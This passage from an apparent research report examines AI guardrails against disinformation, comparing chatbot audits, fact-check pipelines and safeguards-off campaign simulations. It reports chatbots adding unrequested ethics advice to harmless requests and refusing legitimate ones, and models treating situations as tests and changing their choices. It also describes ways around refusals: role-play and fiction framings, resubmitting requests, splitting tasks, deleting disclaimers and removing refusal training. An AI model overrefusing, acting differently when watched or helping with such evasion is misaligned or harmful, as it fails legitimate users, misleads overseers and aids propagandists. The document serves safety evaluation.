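Llama Guard 4 caught slightly fewer of the basic requests than Llama Guard 3, so newer classifiers are not always better. Gpt-oss-safeguard did best by far, but Zhao and colleagues gave it an advantage by including the relevant rule with every request. It also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the legitimate basic requests. It would probably do less well on news, because the request and the rule are usually enough to identify a violation in BabelSafe but not in a request for a false report.

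### Searching the web before writing

A fact-check can use evidence from outside the request. The third test in GlobalLies put one in front of Llama 3.3, with four steps.

1. Llama turns the request into a short search query.
2. A search service returns the five most relevant documents, and the software removes sources from a list of unreliable ones.
3. Llama compares the documents with the claim and labels it factual or non-factual.
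4. If the label is factual, Llama writes the article. Otherwise it refuses.

For this test, Khan and colleagues added 400 requests based on true claims from the same fact-checking sites and translated them into all eight languages. The search reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones. Without the search, Llama failed to refuse most of the requests based on false claims, but it also wrote nearly every article about a true claim. That may be because the true claims sounded less sensational, not because Llama can distinguish true claims from false ones.

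The fact-check worked best for claims about the United States. For several other regions, it worked best when the search was in the local language, such as Urdu for Pakistan and Nepali for Nepal. Searching in Turkish for claims about Cameroon worked less well, and accuracy in Igbo was low for every region. The search language affected errors more than the region did, particularly the number of true claims that Llama labelled non-factual.

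Part of the problem is that Llama was instructed to answer "factual" if the documents supported the claim and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, with no option for documents that did neither. Khan and colleagues suspect that Llama defaulted to "non-factual" in those cases. A third label for missing evidence would let a provider handle them differently, for example by adding a warning to the article. Blocking them all on a public service, where misuse is rare, would mostly stop legitimate requests.

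In another respect, the test was too easy, because its false claims came from fact-checking sites and a search could find the article that had debunked them. *Attacks by Content*, a 2025 paper on protecting AI agents from false information, notes that existing fact-checks are highly effective evidence but may not exist when a claim first appears. It also warns that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, so several results that agree may not be independent confirmation. Fact-checking would be much less effective against an operation that invents a new story every day than GlobalLies suggests.

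NewsGuard, which rates news sources, sells data for a narrower kind of check. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that compares each request and answer with a list of false claims NewsGuard's analysts have already debunked. If there is a match, the model receives the debunking to use in its answer. A second filter limits the model's sources to publishers that NewsGuard considers reliable. This excludes the Pravda Network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims.

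On 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods, the ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim 20% of the time, while the filtered system never did. The filtered system also declined to write an article for the Pravda Network, which several of the chatbots had agreed to do. Its vendor reported these results. With only 30 prompts, the system's true failure rate could be almost 10%, and the vendor reported no test on requests about true claims.

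When a matching system finds no match, it lets the request through, so it should block little true news but will miss every falsehood that no analyst has recorded. When the search in GlobalLies finds nothing, it tends to lead to a refusal, which can stop a new falsehood but also stops true stories that few reliable sites have covered. A provider could match every request and search only when a request names a person or makes a serious accusation, though Llama's refusals already concentrate on named people.

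Khan and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which models would write news articles only when reliable sources confirm the claim, and would cite those sources. Verified journalists would be exempt, since they often report events first. The rule would most restrict people who write in languages such as Igbo, because a search is least likely to confirm their true stories.

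## Tests of whether public chatbots refuse

Most people use a language model through a company's website or app, where guard classifiers, trained refusal and any other filters act together. Researchers audit these services by sending requests for false content, as any user could, and counting how many the service fulfils. An audit rarely shows which guardrail stopped a request, but it is closer to what a propagandist would encounter than a test of one classifier is.

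### Health falsehoods on six platforms

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, April 2026) tested six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025 by sending each one 90 requests for health disinformation. The requests concerned six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Thirty asked for the false text directly, 30 gave the chatbot a role to play and 30 presented the text as fiction.

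The researchers used the default settings and started a new conversation for each request. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact, without a correction or a clear disclaimer. They agreed on every answer.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct, of 30 | Role-play, of 30 | Fiction, of 30 | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
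| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 60% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 67% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 73% |

Gemini looked as safe as Claude and ChatGPT on direct requests but was the worst of the six chatbots on indirect ones. Modi and colleagues point out that tests with a single type of request are still common, and such a test could have given Gemini a perfect score. Indirect requests didn't always work better. Grok complied about half as often when asked to play a role as when asked directly.

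A chatbot that complied with none of the 90 requests could still have a true compliance rate of about 3%, even if the requests were independent. They weren't, because about 15 of them concerned each of the six claims. The result is therefore good evidence of how the chatbot handles those claims and weaker evidence of how it handles others.

A propagandist needs only one chatbot that complies, and someone with access to all six chatbots could have sent every indirect request to Gemini and got 58 usable articles out of 60. The strict refusals of Claude and ChatGPT therefore add little to the cost of producing this kind of content, except for people who give up after trying one chatbot.

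### How the chatbots changed after 2023

Several of the same researchers had run a similar audit two years earlier, reported in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024). In September 2023, the team asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that the alkaline diet cures cancer. Each chatbot received 40 direct requests, which specified invented testimonials, realistic references and an audience such as parents or older people.

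ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts. Google's Bard, which later became Gemini, wrote 37 in 23 minutes, and Meta's Llama 2 wrote 36 on HuggingChat. Copilot and Claude wrote none, and each also refused 80 indirect requests.

Twelve weeks after the first test, Copilot wrote the posts when asked directly, while Claude again refused every request. Menz and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft had weakened Copilot's safeguards deliberately, but the change came long before Microsoft moved Copilot to GPT-5. In 2025, Copilot still fulfilled 47% of direct requests.

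ChatGPT and Google's chatbot appear to have improved, from fulfilling nearly all direct requests in 2023 to none in 2025. Part of ChatGPT's change may come from a difference in how the researchers counted. In 2023, 37 of its 40 posts carried a disclaimer that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor. The researchers counted those posts as disinformation, but in 2025 they excluded any text with a clear disclaimer. Under the later rule, ChatGPT's 2023 score might have been as low as 3 out of 40. Google's improvement is more certain, because only three of Bard's 37 posts had a disclaimer.

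Menz and colleagues also reported their findings to the companies. Anthropic replied, as did Poe, the service the researchers had used to access Claude. The developers of the three chatbots that had written the posts did not reply, even after a reminder.

### Weaker protection than for other hazards

Chatbots refuse requests for misinformation much less often than requests for other harmful content. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tested eight models on both kinds of request in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Enkrypt AI, which contributed to the report, sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

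Software sent each model a series of requests, some plain and some disguised. Each score is the share of requests that led to a rule-breaking answer. "Harmful content" covers criminal planning, weapons, drugs, hate speech and self-harm.

| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
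| Qwen3 235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI (safety training removed) | 80% | 74.5% |

Huihui AI's model (last row), an open-weight model without its safety training, scored almost as high on harmful content as on misinformation. The other models therefore probably scored much lower on harmful content because of their guardrails, not because it is harder to write.

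If Huihui's scores are roughly what an unprotected model would get, Gemini's guardrails stopped about 95% of the harmful content but only 11% of the misinformation. For GPT-5, the figures are over 99% and 79%. The comparison is crude because the models differ in more than their guardrails, but the gap between the two kinds of content is too large for those other differences to explain.

The gap may arise because false content is harder to recognise, or because developers tolerate more of it to avoid over-refusal. *Beyond Spam Bots* doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it finds the highest misinformation scores for war and politics, where facts change quickly and people often disagree. GPT-5 scored 22% on war and 14% on science and technology.

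The gap is more reliable than the exact percentages. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't report how many requests they sent or how they judged the answers. Plain requests succeeded 12% of the time and those using the most effective disguise 48%, so a different mix of plain and disguised requests would have changed the scores. In their third category, toxic language, Huihui's model scored 10%, less than GPT-5 or Gemini, so those scores must reflect something besides refusals.

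*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also supports the general pattern. It sorted requests by the hazard categories of Llama Guard 3 and sent about 200 of them to each model. On average, the models declined about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice, such as medical or financial. Bad advice poses a similar problem for a model to disinformation, because much of the harm from both depends on whether the content is correct.

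### Political falsehoods from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, most models had almost no guardrails against political falsehoods. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked ten models to write news articles about 20 false narratives, including claims that Russia's massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged and that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. Each model wrote six articles per narrative, for a total of 1,200 across all ten models. Producing them all with ChatGPT would have cost about $10.

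People checked the output of seven models. Falcon, an open-weight model, refused 35 of 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 articles. ChatGPT refused three requests and added 12 disclaimers. The other five models did neither. ChatGPT had refused or added a disclaimer 25 times in a preliminary test in March 2023, so it had become more compliant within a few months.

Vykopal and colleagues also found that models supported regional narratives more readily than notorious ones such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They suggest that the training data contained too little about the regional claims for the models to refute them. Adding a paragraph of background to a request made the articles support the false narrative more strongly. An operator can therefore use such a paragraph to supply some of the information a model lacks about recent events.

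The next year, Williams and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute published DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests based on a fictional election disinformation operation. Half concerned false voting information and the other half claims about British members of Parliament. The requests covered four stages of the operation: writing a news article, inventing accounts, writing the accounts' posts and replying to those posts.

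Only three of the 13 models explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests in either half of the test. Across all models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for claims about politicians and 6.8% for voting information. Many older models also gave incoherent answers or avoided the point, which made them less useful for disinformation even without a guardrail. Llama 2 and Gemma, two of the three models that refused most, also refused some of 50 harmless questions about elections. Llama 2's successor, Llama 3, and Gemma's larger relative, Gemini, refused none of them.

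A model that refuses more DisElect requests isn't always better, because many of the requests look innocent. Some ask for a short profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town. Williams and colleagues don't argue that models should refuse every such request. They think refusals alone are unlikely to stop influence operations, and suggest that providers look for patterns of misuse instead.

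In the study, 2,340 readers judged whether texts were written by AI or by people. They took the texts of nine of the 13 models for human more than half the time. Llama 3's texts were the most convincing and were taken for human 62% of the time, more often than texts written by people. Texts about a changed voting date in London were less convincing than those about a politician. Llama 2 did much worse when its refusals were included among the texts, because readers easily recognised them as AI-written.

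Chatbots often write false articles on request even when they can identify the underlying claim as false. About two months before the 2024 US election, *Evaluating the Propensity of Generative AI for Producing Harmful Disinformation* asked three chatbots whether 50 debunked claims were true. In 149 of 150 cases, the chatbot said the claim was false or declined to answer. The study then made 600 requests for articles based on the same claims, using four framings for each claim. GPT-4o wrote the false article 69% of the time, Gemini 36% and Copilot 29%.

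The chatbots complied with 69% of requests that suggested a harmless purpose and 16% of those that revealed a malicious one. They seem to have refused mainly because of the apparent intent rather than because the claim was false, and a propagandist can hide their intent.

Google had restricted Gemini's answers about the election, and Gemini wrote only 6% of the political articles but 65% of the health articles. Such a restriction is effective, but it also blocks legitimate questions on the topic. In the NATO centre's later test, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% on political misinformation. The two tests used different requests and possibly different interfaces, so we can't tell from them whether Google had lifted the restriction.

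### Current state propaganda

The audits so far used invented claims or ones that fact-checkers had already debunked, but a real operation produces new claims every week. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, removes duplicates and rates how much harm each would do if it were false and people believed it. The benchmark uses harmful claims that an automated fact-check has not rated true.

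In July 2026, the researchers asked 17 models for social media posts that promoted these claims. They used four kinds of request, none of which mentioned disinformation or the claim's origin. A judge model counted an answer as compliance if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time.

The researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. This control shows whether a model refuses propaganda specifically or avoids political posts in general.

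| Model | Complied, state claims | Complied, harmless facts | Made the state claim more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 1.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% | 16% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 6% |
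| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 62% |

Claude's low compliance extended to harmless requests. Haiku 4.5 fulfilled only 70% of them, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol fulfilled nearly all the harmless requests but was about five times as likely as Haiku to promote a state claim. Kimi K3 was the best model in the table at distinguishing harmless requests from requests to promote state claims, though it avoided some topics for political reasons. It complied with only 24% of requests about well-documented facts critical of China, and its developer, Moonshot, blocked some of those requests before they reached the model.

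Ministral 14B often invented details that made a claim worse than the original. These exaggerations may suit a propagandist, or they may make the posts easier to discredit. Model size explains little about compliance, since Mistral's smallest and largest models in the test both complied about 90% of the time.

Newer versions sometimes comply more often than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 complied about 3% of the time, while its successor, Opus 5, complied 13% of the time. The increase could reflect weaker guardrails or a deliberate attempt to reduce over-refusal. Newer models have also come out since July, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

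The open-weight model GLM 5.2, unmodified, complied with 76% of the requests, compared with 44% for the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two wrote equally good posts, a propagandist would get about 1.7 times as much usable text per request from GLM. Kimi K3, also open-weight, complied with 25%, but that figure applies only to the unmodified version, and anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its refusals.

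Some of the claims in InfoOps Bench are opinions or predictions, and others may be true even though the fact-check couldn't confirm them. A model that promotes such a claim helps a state campaign but does not necessarily write disinformation. The models also had no web search, so they often had to judge claims about events their training data couldn't have covered. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect higher compliance in other languages.

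### How the results depend on the test

Results for the same companies varied widely across the three recent audits. The table gives compliance rates. The last column covers only Google's Gemini models, not its open-weight Gemma models.

| Company | Well-known health falsehoods, November 2025 | Mixed misinformation, published April 2026 | State claims, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 6% | 9–13% |
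| OpenAI | 0% | 17% | 44–54% |
| Google | 64% | 71% | 63–65% |
| Meta | 73% | not tested | 66% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 74% | 62–67% |
| Mistral | not tested | 47% | 88–91% |

Anthropic did best each time, but OpenAI's result ranges from none to about half. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the models tested, but the choice of claims probably matters more. ChatGPT's training data includes many rebuttals of the claim that vaccines cause autism, but it can't include a rebuttal of a claim that Iranian television made last week. An audit of famous falsehoods therefore overstates how often a chatbot would refuse a new one.

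*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, found a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.7 refused outright in 54% of cases when the argument concerned a settled fact, but only 39% when it concerned a contested question, as much political propaganda does.

#### Answers between refusal and compliance

Many answers are neither refusals nor usable propaganda. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post for every request in InfoOps Bench, so its refusal rate was zero. But 35% of the posts left out most of what made the claim harmful, and many of its posts said that the claim was false or doubtful. Counting only refusals would make the model look as permissive as Ministral.

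An audit can also undercount the texts an operator could use. Modi and colleagues did not count a text with a clear disclaimer as disinformation, which makes sense if an ordinary reader sees the answer in the chatbot, but an operator can delete the disclaimer. In the 2023 audit, ChatGPT and Bard put their disclaimers after the references at the end of the post, where they were easy to find and remove. Under the cost formula, such a post is usable because it needs only a light edit. The two zeros in the 2025 audit may therefore exclude some texts that an operator could have used, though the published counts don't separate disclaimers from refusals.

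A story in which a character praises an alkaline diet is hard to pass off as news, but a fictional news article needs almost no editing. Coding both as fiction, or both as disinformation, hides this difference, which matters to a disinformation operator. *DeflectBench* preserves more of this difference by separately counting refusals, answers with disclaimers, answers that label the fallacy, and answers with no warning. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled most of what it wrote, while GPT-5.5 wrote text without any warning more than 40 times as often as Claude did.

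The 2024 election study gave each false article a harm score from 1 to 4. An article scored higher if it lacked a disclaimer or named real people or organisations that the request hadn't mentioned. Gemini wrote false articles more often than Copilot (36% against 29%), but its articles were less harmful on average (2.0 against 2.4). Multiplying each chatbot's rate by its average score gives both an expected harm of 0.7, compared with 2.0 for GPT-4o. The score is somewhat arbitrary, since a missing disclaimer counts as much as naming a real person, and a single researcher assigned it with GPT-4o's help.

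#### The platform and the model behind it

The same model can refuse in one chatbot and comply in another. In September 2023, ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-4, but only ChatGPT wrote the false health posts. Menz and colleagues concluded that Microsoft had probably added its own filters to Copilot. By contrast, they found that Claude refused both on Poe and on Anthropic's own site. Llama 2 wrote the posts on Poe, so Poe's filters could not explain Claude's refusals.

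ChatGPT's perfect score in November 2025 applies only to the consumer version, but an operator who wants thousands of posts would probably use a developer interface, which lets software send requests directly to the model. Such an interface may lack the consumer chatbot's filters, and it lets the customer set standing instructions for every conversation. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information* describes an earlier study in which Modi and other researchers used such instructions to try to turn five models into health disinformation chatbots. The researchers called on developers to build safeguards into these interfaces too.

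#### One attempt or many

Most audits send each request once, but a propagandist can resend a refused request. If a chatbot refuses half of all requests at random, four attempts produce at least one text 94% of the time. Menz and colleagues note that resubmitting a request easily overcame the few refusals they got from Bard and Llama 2.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested models with requests for medical disinformation over four consecutive rounds. An OpenAI model in Copilot refused in 15 of 50 cases (30%) and wrote the disinformation in the other 35, while DeepSeek's models wrote nearly all of what was requested. If the OpenAI model had the same independent chance of refusing in each round, a 30% rate of refusing in all four rounds would correspond to a rate of about 74% in a single round.

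Repeating a request helps less when a chatbot refuses for a consistent reason. Claude refused all 120 requests that Menz and colleagues sent it in September 2023, and they found no sign that a few more would have worked. Repeated attempts may also alert the provider, but researchers usually stop after a few hundred requests and don't report whether the provider noticed.

#### Refusing propaganda and recognising it

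A chatbot that refuses to write propaganda can still repeat it by mistake. In 2026, NewsGuard tested Claude on ten false claims from Iranian state-affiliated or pro-Iranian sources. Claude gave false information in 4 of 20 answers to ordinary users' questions, but in none of its answers to requests with a malicious purpose. One of those four answers cited an Iranian state-controlled newspaper.

Still, the same companies tend to do well on both. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* reports on a benchmark that measures whether models recognise and reject Russian propaganda. Anthropic's models came first and Mistral's finished in the bottom third, much as in InfoOps Bench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers and could have favoured Anthropic's models, although disinformation experts checked its grading.

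### Images, voice and video

All of these audits tested text, and there is much less evidence on other media. Williams and colleagues cite a test of three image generators by Logically AI, a company that tracks misinformation. The generators accepted more than 85% of its requests, which concerned politics in the United States, Britain and India. The British requests were about crime, immigration and civil unrest.

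That acceptance rate is close to the compliance rate of the most permissive text models, but it does not measure whether the pictures looked real. The tools are also several generations old. None of the audits covers cloned voices or synthetic video, and the results for text are a poor guide to either. A provider can block a politician's face or voice without deciding whether a claim is true, which may make some refusals easier than they are for text. Disclaimers could also work better, because a watermark across a video is harder to remove than a sentence at the end of an article.

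## Tests with the safeguards switched on and off

A developer can come close to isolating the effect of the guardrails by giving the same tasks to the released model and to a version with the safeguards off. This test also shows how much the chatbot would have helped if it had complied, which an audit that counts refusals can't show.

Comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of the guardrails in this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the models work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and someone asks for help with fraud or a violent attack. But the comparison doesn't show what either model could do for a criminal without its guardrails.

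In April 2026, Anthropic published its first comparison of how its models handle influence operations with safeguards on and off. It calls the versions with safeguards off "helpful-only" models and gives them less of the training that teaches Claude to refuse harmful requests.

### How the released models respond

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives results for 600 single requests, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Claude had to decline 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to obtain election misinformation, and fulfil 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material, so refusing everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8%.

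In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report that accompanies the model, scored harmful and legitimate requests separately. Opus 5 declined all of the harmful requests and only 0.17% of the legitimate ones. Scores this close to perfect can't distinguish one model from another, and they depend on how easily a model can recognise the harmful requests. Opus 5 complied with 13% of the requests for state propaganda in InfoOps Bench, none of which mentioned disinformation.

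Longer conversations are harder for the models. In Anthropic's April test, a simulated user worked towards an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. If each conversation with Opus 4.7 had an independent 6% chance of failure, an operator who started ten conversations would have a 46% chance of getting improper help at least once, though not necessarily a usable post.

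For Opus 5, Anthropic added 120 conversations about elections, ten for each of 12 scenarios. In one scenario, the user wanted fabricated election claims packaged as viral content. Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every conversation on Claude's consumer site. The system card gives the share of appropriate responses with and without this prompt, which shows the effect of this one guardrail.

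| Model | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 93% |

The margins of error are 3 to 6 percentage points, so the system prompt had no clear effect on these conversations. It works better on single harmful requests. Across 16 policy areas, Anthropic found that the prompt raised Claude Fable 5.1's share of harmless answers from 94.7% to 99.5%, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from zero to 0.3%. Most requests in that test had nothing to do with elections, and many of the failures without the prompt involved illegal drugs.

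Anthropic also replaced its influence-operation test conversations when it tested Fable 5.1. The new set has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Some requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code, editing text or sorting posts, and the simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose gradually. Partial help counts as a failure, which makes this test stricter than one that counts only finished propaganda. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model handled influence-operation conversations less well than Opus 5.

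### Running a whole campaign

The comparison with safeguards on and off uses a larger task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, describes a test in which the model runs a campaign on simulated social media. The model has tools for using the platforms and must deal with moderation and other resistance.

In the voter suppression scenario, the user tells the model to create a fake grassroots campaign that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the polarization scenario, the model must find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. Each of the two scenarios has 70 success criteria, and the score is the average share of criteria the model meets.

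| Safeguards-off model | Voter suppression | Polarization | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 38% |

The fully trained versions scored close to 0% because they generally refused from the start. In its April update, Anthropic wrote that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks without safeguards. That fits the averages in the table, but the individual scores varied. Opus 4.6 also met more than half the criteria for voter suppression, while Mythos Preview met fewer than half for polarization.

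Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview would still need substantial human direction for most steps of an operation. It was weak at managing personas and account networks, and at coordinating their posts. External evaluators reached similar conclusions.

For Opus 5, Anthropic made the simulation harder and more realistic. The model had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could create accounts, and it could read replies to its posts. It also faced bans and limits on how often it could post, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level of difficulty, up from three in earlier releases. The table gives the median score at the hardest level.

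| Safeguards-off model | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Polarization, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The trained versions again refused. These scores aren't comparable with the April percentages because both the simulation and the scoring changed. Among the safeguards-off versions, Opus 5.5 later did better than Opus 5 but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

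Opus 5 earned 81% of the points for polarization, yet Anthropic judged it well below the level needed to run an operation by itself. Both can be true, since real platforms are probably harder to deceive than simulated ones. But Anthropic doesn't say what score it would consider high enough, so readers can't check its judgement against the table.

### Why a score near zero overstates the effect

Refusals may remove less of the uplift in practice than the drop from 59.5% to almost nothing suggests. Both scenarios involve open requests for something that Anthropic's rules forbid, while a real operator can hide the purpose and ask for one piece of work at a time.

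In a cybersecurity test of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tests AI safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with help from a weaker model. Propaganda is probably easier to divide this way, because a single post is already a finished product and looks like ordinary writing.

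The comparison also omits open-weight models. Suppose an operator could download one as capable as the safeguards-off Sonnet 5. If Opus 5 refused, the operator would drop from 23.5 points to 18.5 on voter suppression and from 26 to 22 on polarization, rather than to zero. Running the same simulation on the best open-weight models would measure the actual drop.

In other ways, the test may understate the effect of guardrails. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 results exclude the automated monitoring and later investigations that apply to the public service. A campaign that lasts for weeks gives a provider many chances to notice it, so account monitoring could matter more for a campaign than for a single post.

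#### From completed tasks to costs

The scores don't show how much money or time a model saves. Suppose a campaign takes a team 100 hours, and a model meets 60% of the success criteria. The work behind those criteria might take people 20 of the 100 hours, or 80, and that is the most time the model could save. Time spent directing and checking the model reduces the saving.

Anthropic also reports no scores for people. A novice with scheduling software might score 10 out of 32 or might score 25, and the model's uplift over that person would be very different in each case. The test focuses on what a model can do autonomously, but the Kenyan operator who ordered posts in batches of fifty didn't need an autonomous model. A person who chose the strategy and had Claude write the posts could save a lot of time even if Claude failed at managing accounts.

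#### A developer testing its own model

Anthropic wrote the scenarios, set the scoring rules and decided what the scores meant. It has a commercial interest in showing that its models refuse reliably and that the unprotected versions are not yet dangerous. The external evaluation of Mythos Preview reduces this concern, but most outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they have no access to the safeguards-off versions. They could run a similar comparison on an open-weight model by testing it before and after removing its refusal training.

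A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its general safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic offers little evidence of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The audit didn't focus on influence campaigns, so the percentages may not apply to them. If they do, released models might refuse less often in real use than in the simulation, and safeguards-off models might be more capable than their scores suggest.

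### A trial that would measure the saving

Researchers would need to time people as they write to measure how much guardrails raise the cost of producing misleading content. They could randomly assign volunteers to write without a model, with a released model, or with a version of that model that has its safeguards switched off. Everyone would receive the same brief, such as writing misleading posts about an invented candidate, and nobody would publish the posts. The researchers would record all the time spent, including time lost to refusals and rejected drafts. Judges who didn't know how a post was written would decide whether it was usable.

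Let *T*₀ be the average time per usable post without a model, *T*ᵤ the time with the unguarded model and *T*₉ the time with the guarded one. The share of the saving that guardrails take back is

(*T*₉ − *T*ᵤ)/(*T*₀ − *T*ᵤ).

The earlier cost example shows what such a trial might find. A person needs 360 seconds to write a post by hand and 72 seconds to prompt for and review a draft. Of the unguarded model's drafts, 90% are usable. The guarded model refuses half of all requests, and a refusal takes as long as a review. A fourth group could use an open-weight model whose drafts are usable 81% of the time.

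| Group | Seconds per usable post | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 360 | 100% |
| Guarded model | 160 | 29% |
| Open-weight model | 89 | 3% |
| Unguarded model | 80 | 0% |

Without the fourth group in the trial, guardrails would appear to reduce the saving by 29%, although a propagandist who could switch models would lose only 3% of it.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. If times within each group had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about ten people per group would usually be enough to detect the 80-second difference between the guarded and unguarded models. Detecting the nine-second difference between the open-weight and unguarded models would take about 700 people per group.

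Such a trial would also measure the speedup factor *α*, which Musser had to estimate from studies of programmers. It would reveal less about the effect of account monitoring, since a few hours of writing might not lead to a ban. To measure that effect, the researchers would need to run the trial for weeks on ordinary accounts or have the provider simulate bans at a known rate.

None of the tests described so far measures disinformation in this way. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes uplift trials of this kind, but on biological risks. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a later biology exercise in which graders estimated the time Mythos 5.2 had saved. They thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Such estimates cost less than running a control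 group, but people can be wrong about whether AI saves any time at all.

### When AI help makes writing slower

Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, expected AI to speed up the writing of counterspeech but found that it slowed writers down. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful comment without being abusive. Like much propaganda, it consists of short persuasive texts for social media, although its purpose is very different.

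Ten people each chose three hateful comments from a set of eight and wrote a reply to each by hand. They then answered the same three comments with an AI tool in their browser. They had to enter their own ideas and choose a style and length, and the tool then used the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to produce three suggestions, which they could edit.

The average time per reply rose 54%, from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes. Other participants rated the AI-assisted replies higher on all five measures of quality, including persuasiveness, and the difference was largest for empathy. The tool may therefore have improved the replies but slowed the writers down.

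Everyone wrote by hand first, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of doing the task a second time. Familiarity with the comments should have made the second round faster, in which case the tool slowed people by more than 54%. Tiredness and learning a new interface would have made it slower. Random assignment, or having half the group start with the tool, would have dealt with this problem. Half the participants also described their thoughts aloud as they worked, and the researchers recruited all ten through their own networks.

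Even if this result were reliable, it wouldn't show that AI slows propagandists down. The tool required people to contribute ideas and compare three drafts for every reply, whereas a propagandist can generate fifty posts at once and skim them. The result is more relevant to someone who carefully develops a few personas. That person might use the model to write better rather than faster, and a trial that measured only time wouldn't detect that benefit.

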